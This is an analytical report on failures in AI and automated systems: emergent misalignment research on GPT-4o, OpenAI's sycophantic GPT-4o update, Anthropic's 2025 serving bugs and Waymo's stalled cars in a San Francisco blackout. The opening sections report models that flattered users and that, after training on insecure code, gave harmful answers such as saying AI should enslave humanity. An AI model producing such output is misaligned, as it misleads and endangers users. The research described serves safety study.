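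The most striking evidence for this argument came out early in 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in Nature, fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One answer, to a request for philosophical reflections, was that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of these unrelated questions, it gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

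Their controls make it hard to see how anyone could have predicted this from the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code when the user said it was for teaching. The 20 per cent figure overstates how common the behaviour was, because it comes from questions chosen to show it. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

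The result surprised specialists too. AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026). The post gives no figures, so it is poor evidence of how surprised they were, but OpenAI's own researchers also described the phenomenon as surprising.

Those researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which a human reviewer would find harder to reject, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement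 learning to reward bad answers.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found patterns that correspond to kinds of character, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. On this account, the flawed examples had strengthened a villainous character the model already contained. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar patterns in four other models to stories about villains and domination in ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues could also undo the damage with about 200 harmless examples.

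Behaviour is still hard to forecast even when the mechanism is known. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading AI models could predict if a given set of training data would increase a given fault, such as sycophancy, in a given model. The score measured how often a forecaster assigned a higher risk to a case that went wrong than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.50. The leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that read the data for signs of bad character and combined them with past results reached 0.80. Such forecasts are useful but far from reliable, and the study covered training on example answers, whereas the suspected cause at OpenAI was a reward signal.

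Researchers do not agree on where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested openly available models at successive stages of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before the stage that uses people's preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preference data can push models towards agreement, but only in some contexts. These results suggest that an engineer weighing the new thumbs-up signal in early 2025 could not have known how much flattery it would cause. The models studied were not GPT-4o, however, and the results do not contradict OpenAI's account of this update.

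The argument is therefore sound about prediction, but if nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its training, a developer has more reason to test the trained model, especially for known faults. Betley and colleagues detected emergent misalignment by questioning a trained model, without needing a theory of it. Sycophancy was even easier to detect, because researchers had already described it and written questions to test for it.

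### Where the uncertainty ended

The exact behaviour of HH was hard to predict. Nobody seems to have known beforehand that this combination of changes would weaken the primary signal so much, and research on trained behaviour makes it doubtful that any affordable study of the recipe would have shown it. OpenAI can fairly attribute that part to uncertainty, but staff had warned about relying too heavily on user signals, so the direction of the risk was known, though not its size.

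OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy was a planning error. People inside the company had discussed sycophancy, its own rules forbade it, and Sharma and colleagues had found it in two earlier OpenAI models. Running their questions on HH would have taken very little effort compared with the possible harm to hundreds of millions of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on its own tests, so it recognised the need but released the update before meeting it. The developers' point about thousands of possible tests is weak here, because OpenAI had already identified this one as needed.

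The decision to overrule the testers is harder to judge. "Slightly off" is a vague objection, and testers may have had similar, unfounded doubts about earlier versions. As with the alerts discussed under Pearl Harbor, the policy matters more than the single dismissal. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it could have spent a few days on every doubt its testers raised, even if most were mistaken. Instead it gave them no power to delay a release, so the one check likely to notice flattery did not work as a safeguard.

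OpenAI responded quickly to HH, issuing a partial fix about two days after the release was complete, but it was slower to address the wider problem of sycophancy. The version it restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them, and he had asked colleagues to look into it.

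The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. How far any version caused the crises is disputed.

### Whether later releases applied the lesson

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It said it would block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and more detailed notes on each update.

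OpenAI acted on its promise about testing within months. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. An independent test would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI both trained against sycophancy and measured it, but such a large reduction in users' conversations is probably real. In October the company added a test for emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

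The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. When they faced losing it again in early 2026, some tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In a memo to staff that December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful. The GPT-5 figures predate the memo, so they cannot show whether that adjustment was enough.

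Training rewards still had unintended effects after the GPT-4o update. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher at OpenAI noticed that the model kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, and asked colleagues to include the words in a check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. The rise did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, as it explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit had spread to conversations that did not use the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it picked up the habit too.

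The goblin habit harmed nobody, and spending months searching for its origin was reasonable. The case supports the developers' claim that a reward can change behaviour far from its target. OpenAI also handled the observations better than it had in April 2025. It followed up a researcher's odd remark with a count, and when employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress it.

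## Claude's degraded answers, 2025: three faults at once

Anthropic's Claude began giving worse answers a few months after the flattery in GPT-4o, but because of faults in the servers and software that run the finished models rather than in training. Users started complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and found three separate faults. It described them on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company does not usually publish so much about its infrastructure, but it wrote that "the scope and complexity of these issues" justified it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

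### What went wrong

Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it directly through Anthropic or through two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, and Anthropic tries to make the answers equally good on all of them.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured some servers for a forthcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing (how work is spread among servers), and the share began to rise, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this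 period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share of requests affected never exceeded 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and was below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September and gave 18 September as the completion date for Bedrock, the last of the three services.

The second fault corrupted Claude's output. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on its TPU servers, and a feature meant to save time began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A Thai greeting might appear in an English answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected the larger models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company did not say what share of requests was affected.

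The third fault was in how Claude chooses its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random from the most probable, usually the smallest group that covers 99 or 99.9 per cent of the total. The models are too large for one chip, so the software has to rank probabilities spread over dozens of chips.

In December 2024, engineers had discovered that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token. The models calculate probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, turns some of them into more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. This can make two steps disagree about the same probability. For example, one step might calculate the highest probability as 0.4012, while the 16-bit format stores it as 0.4004 because its values in that range are about 0.002 apart. If another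 step then searches the 16-bit values for a token with a probability of at least 0.4012, it finds none, and the best token is lost. Anthropic added a workaround.

By August 2025, engineers had traced the mismatch to a compiler setting. They rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which should have made mistakes only among the least probable ones. For some model configurations and some numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results. The rewrite went live on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). Engineers first saw the effects in the small model Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from it on 4 September. They withdrew it from Opus 3 on 12 September,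 after users' complaints about that model matched the fault. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model too as a precaution.

### The complexity explanation

Anthropic attributed much of the delay to the overlap between the faults. Each caused different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random and pointed to no single cause. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. One person could therefore keep getting poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Programmers discussing the post also stressed how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

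Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

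All of this is believable, but the overlap cannot explain the first 20 days. Until 25 August there was only the routing fault, which was hard to detect because it affected so few requests. Suppose Claude answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly when requests are routed properly and 60 per cent when they are misrouted. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, and testers would need roughly 250,000 questions to tell that drop from chance. If 16 per cent were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which 1,000 questions would probably reveal.

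That assumes the test questions go through the same routing system as customers' requests. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch errors like this one, so its earlier tests may well have bypassed the fault. In that case, a larger test would not have helped.

Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which chance variation can hide a real decline. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made the evaluations even less sensitive. The company knew that online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, credits "detailed community reports" with helping the company isolate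 the faults.

Willison remarked in August 2025 that users' complaints about a chatbot getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Such complaints gave the engineers a reason to doubt the next one, as the false alarms before Pearl Harbor did for those who received them.

### Normal accidents

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives this kind of explanation its best theoretical support. It begins with Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. A reading on another instrument led them to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was small, and the operators' actions were reasonable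 if one believed the instruments.

Perrow traces accidents like this to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow argues that a system with both properties is bound to have an accident eventually, however rarely. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Reorganisation has its limits too, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, which conflicts with the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

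Claude's compiler fault is a good example of interactive complexity. The engineers' workaround for one problem had hidden another, and they exposed the second when they properly fixed the first. But there was little tight coupling. Anthropic could restore its earlier code, which is how it dealt with two of the three faults, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not return the reactor to the previous day's state. Perrow puts complex but loosely coupled organisations, such as universities, in a separate category because they usually have time to recover from surprises. His theory therefore supports Anthropic's account of why the compiler fault arose much more than its account of why the whole episode lasted more than a month.

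Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, doubts that the theory explains much. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), he argued that it applies to a very small class of accidents and that nobody has defined complexity and coupling well enough to measure them. In 2001 he argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979. Hopkins regards this as an ordinary failure of management. Three Mile Island looks much less like bad luck on the first and third of the five questions, whether someone had raised the problem and whether it had happened before.

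Perrow would have accepted part of this, because he thought that most accidents come from the failure of a single component or from poor management. He later counted the Bhopal disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among these.

Another reply came from researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied organisations that run dangerous and complicated systems with remarkably few accidents. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed these ideas, describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and held a ceremony the next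 day to commend him.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses that he mostly agreed with Perrow. The Berkeley group's evidence does show that people can look for trouble without knowing what form it will take, though the group never claimed that good organisation prevents every accident.

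The Carl Vinson's standard would have required Anthropic to treat the first complaints in early August as a possible symptom of a fault and investigate at once. That standard is probably too high for a chatbot. A loose tool on a flight deck can wreck an engine and kill a pilot, while most bad answers from Claude waste a few minutes of someone's time. Under Hand's formula, the smaller harm justifies less vigilance, but it doesn't justify going three weeks without a check that would have taken very little effort.

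Perrow's theory is awkward for a company to rely on, because he concluded that some systems that will inevitably have accidents are not worth running. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power because their accidents could be catastrophic, restricted genetic engineering and shipping, and kept air travel and chemical plants while trying to improve them. A company that calls its failures inevitable must therefore also show that it can tolerate the worst of them, or at least that its customers and the public can. Anthropic could easily show this for a few weeks of degraded answers, but if a failure had killed people, calling it inevitable would be an argument for switching the system off.

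### The five questions, fault by fault

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the routing fault in early August, and its post mentions no earlier case. Engineers could easily have checked for it by counting the short requests that reached servers meant for long ones. This count needs only the length of each request and the server that received it, not the content or quality of the answers, so neither privacy rules nor noisy evaluations would have prevented it. Anthropic later published the misrouted share for each platform, which suggests that it had the necessary records. An alarm on that number would also have been a safeguard when the load-balancing change made the fault worse. The misconfiguration may have been an ordinary mistake, but letting it run for 30 days before starting to install a fix was a planning error.

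The corrupted output was also easy to detect automatically, and Anthropic has tested new releases for unexpected characters since the incident. That test looks more obvious in hindsight. Still, the lost tokens of December 2024 had already shown that choosing tokens on TPUs was easy to get wrong, which was a reason to examine this part of the system more closely.

In a status notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported that a change to the software that runs the models had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until early on 28 August. The dates suggest that this was the corruption fault. If so, Anthropic acted within three days on Opus 4.1 but left the same fault on Sonnet 4 for another five. Finding it on one model was a good reason to check the others that same day.

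The compiler fault is a fair candidate for unavoidable uncertainty. Engineers had spent months investigating the original problem and had found and fixed its cause, so they had good reason to think the workaround was no longer needed. The deeper fault appeared only in certain configurations and could disappear when they investigated it. They might have found it by comparing the approximate method with an exact one across many combinations of settings, but before the rewrite they had no particular reason to test that method rather than the many other parts they could have tested.

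The five questions, strictly applied, still leave some doubt. The same code had dropped the most probable token before, so engineers had some warning, and they could have removed the workaround in a separate, later release to see what happened. They also learned during the investigation that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow. If someone had timed it again before August and switched, the fault would have disappeared without anyone knowing about it. These are modest criticisms of work that seems to have been careful. The eight days between withdrawing the code from Haiku 3.5 and from Opus 3 are harder to excuse, especially as users' reports prompted the second withdrawal.

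An unforeseeable cause does not excuse slow detection, because people can detect a fault without understanding it. To notice that answers from one group of servers had become worse, Anthropic needed only a reliable measurement and a list of recent changes to those servers, not a theory of compilers. A small enough decline will still escape any practical test for a while. An organisation can fairly cite that limit, but it is a separate defence that requires evidence of how large the effect was and what the organisation's tests could measure.

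Faults that make a system fail outright are much easier to catch. In January 2026 a mismatch in settings overloaded some of Anthropic's servers, and users of Opus 4.5 had errors for about two hours over two incidents. The log in Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) shows a fix 12 minutes after the company announced that it was investigating. Software can count failed requests automatically, whereas a poor answer counts as a success until somebody judges it. This is a good reason for quality faults to take longer to catch, but it applies less to misrouted requests and stray Thai characters, which software can count just as easily as failed requests.

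### Another round of complaints in 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run evaluations on its live systems, make its tests more sensitive, and develop better tools for following up users' reports. Another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Anthropic's programming tools rather than to the models or the servers running them.

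On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude write worse code.

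Anthropic's explanation closely resembled the one from 2025. The changes had affected different users at different times, the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation, and "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) also describes the changes as overlapping, but the dates only partly support this. Anthropic reversed the first change on 7 April and fixed the second on 10 April, before it made the third. At most two changes were active at the same time, and only for 12 days.

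Uncertainty hardly explains the first change. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss of quality, and the company accepted it, told users, and later called it the wrong choice. Uncertainty is a more plausible explanation for the bug in idle sessions, which got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. When Anthropic later gave the code to its newer model Opus 4.7, along with the other code needed to understand it, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug, so the most convenient check may not have been available in time. But the change applied only to sessions that had been idle for an hour, so an obvious test was to leave a session idle that long and then continue it for several turns. The same experiments might have hidden the bug there too.

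The instruction to be brief was a planning error. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks and found no decline, but when the company ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a drop of 3 per cent. Anthropic could have run the broader set before the release, and has since promised to do so for every such change.

The recurrence was at least partly a failure to learn, because Anthropic's tests again missed what users noticed, and the company again took weeks to connect complaints with particular changes. But the new causes had little in common with those of 2025, and evaluations on live servers would have exposed the idle-session bug only if they had included an hour's pause. Anthropic also reacted faster once a fault had begun. The idle-session bug lasted 15 days and the harmful instruction four, while the routing fault had lasted 30 days before Anthropic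 began to fix it.

A change that everyone knew about may also have drawn attention away from the bug. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered complaints by saying that Anthropic had lowered the default effort because users thought Claude was consuming too many tokens. His explanation was true and accounted for some of the complaints, but not for Claude losing track of its own work. By late April, Fortune was reporting that some users felt "gaslit" and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

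According to The Decoder, apparent declines in a model often turn out to be faults in the tools or infrastructure around it. In August 2025, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that a rise in complaints was only noise. After two confirmed cases of such faults in eight months, it has much less reason to wait before investigating the next rise.

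## Waymo's stalled cars, 2025: a citywide power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis stalled all over San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. Most of the trouble had one cause, a fire at an electrical substation, whereas Anthropic's three faults had overlapped by coincidence. The power failed at about 1:09 pm, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. About 21,000 still had no power on Sunday morning, and PG&E was still restoring service on Monday.

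Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Some stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, according to Friedman (2025), in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*.

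### Waymo's account

The company explained the stoppage three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came in "a concentrated spike" and staff fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

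The post did not include the number of stopped cars or how long they were stopped. Waymo also withheld the number at a regulator's conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but disclosed it three weeks later in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above the usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent of these ended when the car drove on by itself.

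Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

Waymo's figures are consistent with its post. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, about 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings, or 77 per cent, involved no long stop. The true share is probably higher, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. But the total for the day includes the quiet afternoon, so it is a poor guide to the hour when the queue formed. The filing also omits how long the stops lasted, although the commission's judge had asked, so it doesn't separate a two-minute wait in gridlock, which hardly matters, from a 40-minute stop that can block a street.

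The post and the filing differ slightly on why Waymo suspended the service. The post mentions the length of the power cut and the city's advice to stay off the roads, while the filing describes the surge in requests. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo that day and asked it to remove the cars, according to an article reposted by Lightsource.

### Blocked streets and a busy hotline

San Francisco's transport, fire, police and emergency agencies gave their account in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked city transit vehicles in seven of these incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes.

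The fire department's records contain three cases. Firefighters who arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. Another car stopped an ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked Grant Avenue near a building fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told companies to keep their cars away.

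Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy because 911 calls were about 40 per cent above average.

These records probably miss some incidents, since crews in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city had documented at least four. The agencies acknowledge that they often cannot separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. They do not say what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

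### Requests that arrive together

Nobody at Waymo could have known that the substation would burn on 20 December, because the date of a power cut is a matter of chance. But power cuts are "pretty common" in San Francisco, as a presenter on KQED remarked, and a company can plan for one without knowing when it will happen. If a city has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a cut this large, a company that operates in ten such cities for five years has a 92 per cent chance of experiencing at least one, assuming the cuts are independent.

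A company can also work out much of what a large power cut will do. An imaginary fleet has 600 cars and five remote assistants, who each need a minute to answer a request. In any minute, each car has a 1 in 600 chance of reaching a dark signal and asking for help. If signals fail separately, the fleet sends an average of one request a minute. More than five requests arrive in the same minute only about once in 1,700 minutes, and the extra car then waits just a minute longer, so five assistants seem more than enough for separate failures.

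Then a substation fails, and 200 cars request help within ten minutes. The assistants answer 50 of them in those ten minutes. The other 150 have to wait, the last of them for another half hour. The fleet normally sends 600 requests in ten hours, so the power cut raises the day's total by only a third, and a manager who looked only at daily totals would see little reason for concern.

Treating the requests as independent badly underestimates the risk. If they were independent and averaged ten every ten minutes, 200 in ten minutes would be practically impossible. But signals that share a substation fail together, and cars running the same software respond to them in the same way, so the requests are linked, as the parts of Paté-Cornell's perfect storms can be.

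In a real queue, a waiting car may also block others and so lengthen the queue. A comment published by Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others in the images from that Saturday. Staff may have to move one car before they can free another, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

Hiring more staff is an expensive solution because the imaginary fleet would need 20 assistants to keep up with the surge, and they would have almost nothing to do on most days. It would be cheaper to tell every car that the district has lost power, so that it no longer treats a dark signal as unusual. If this removed nine requests in ten, only 20 would arrive in the ten minutes, and the original five assistants could handle them easily.

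Waymo has since done something similar. By the end of January it could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It had also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. KQED reported in March that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, and Waymo says it can add operators when demand rises, but it is hard to tell from the ratio alone what happens when many cars in one city need help at once.

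### What the city had warned about

San Francisco had complained about stopped driverless cars for years. SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) reports that emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about them in late May 2022. Cars had blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours. The agency and other city bodies asked the CPUC to let fleets grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars, so that problems caused by scale would appear while they were still small.

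Most of those early cases involved Cruise, a competitor. The city accepted that Waymo might have had fewer complaints because it was better or because its cars had driven fewer miles without a driver. In August 2023 the CPUC (2023) questioned both companies and the fire department about unexpected stops, and on 10 August it authorised Waymo's paid driverless service. The city asked for a rehearing, and SFMTA called interference with emergency crews "a continuing threat".

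A more specific warning came on 8 June 2025, during another emergency in the city. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. The next day, SFMTA (2025) and the police and fire departments wrote to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to ask for stronger rules on such hotlines. An upcoming state law would require companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds, and the agencies wanted companies to report how often they met that limit.

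### The five questions applied

The queue, the hotline and the timing of the suspension need separate verdicts.

Waymo knew that its cars sometimes requested confirmation from staff at dark signals. The company wrote in its post that this approach dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it was now changing the approach "to match our current scale". So Waymo had records of how often cars made requests in a small cut, and it knew how many cars it had. Scaling those records up to a third of the city would have taken little effort. Unusual traffic would have made the estimate rough, but it would probably have shown that there could be more requests than staff could handle. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Waymo had worried about a surge of requests, and the city did not predict one when it complained about stopped cars. Even so, failing to prepare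 for the queue was a planning error, although the queue's exact size was uncertain.

In its filing, Waymo called the circumstances "a novel challenge". The city agencies replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes "will happen", whether people call them "long tail events", "edge cases" or "novel challenges". Waymo is right that it had not had so many cars facing so many dark signals before. But Waymo chose the size of its fleet and chose to have its cars ask for confirmation.

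The hotline is the clearest case of planning error, because the same kind of failure had happened in June. An emergency that disables many cars also makes many dispatchers call at once, so the hotline needs spare staff just when the company is busiest. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo's incident-response manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps".

Whether Waymo responded promptly depends on when it should have noticed the trouble. It suspended the service within an hour of the surge, which is reasonably fast. But it had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities, and dispatchers began calling the hotline at around the same time. Suspending rides also does not clear the streets at once, and the city received most of its incident reports between 6 pm and 8 pm. Because the cars were handling the outage during the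 afternoon and people needed transport, stopping the whole service at 3 pm might have seemed an overreaction. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips into the part of the city without power.

### Was stopping the safeguard?

Waymo can reply that the fourth question, about safeguards, counts in its favour. The company designed its cars to wait when they are unsure, so that they don't enter a junction wrongly. A car that guesses wrong at a dark signal may kill a pedestrian, while one that waits usually delays people by a few minutes. Waymo told KQED that most of the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. Critics who wanted the cars to be bolder at dark junctions would have had a much stronger complaint if one had hit somebody.

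This is a good defence of the rule for a single car. Waiting is safe if the car is not in anyone's way and somebody answers soon, as normally happens when only a few cars are waiting. During the power cut, the answers came late and the stopped cars were in the path of emergency vehicles. The safeguard against a collision depended on a small group of people who were also handling requests from every other car. Waymo needed another safeguard for when those people were too busy, such as having cars that had waited a long time pull over to the kerb if there was room.

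Goytia (2025) wrote in *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that the power cut exposed "operational challenges" for large driverless fleets. "Operational" seems the right word, since the driving software mostly did what its designers intended.

### The inquiries and their results

Within days, a top state regulator said it was looking into the stalled cars, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The city held its hearing on 2 March. Waymo apologised and described its changes, but declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

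In April the DMV adopted new rules, described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. They must also report immobilised vehicles. These rules address much of what went wrong in December, but the 30-second requirement comes from a law passed in 2024, so California had recognised the problem before the power cut.

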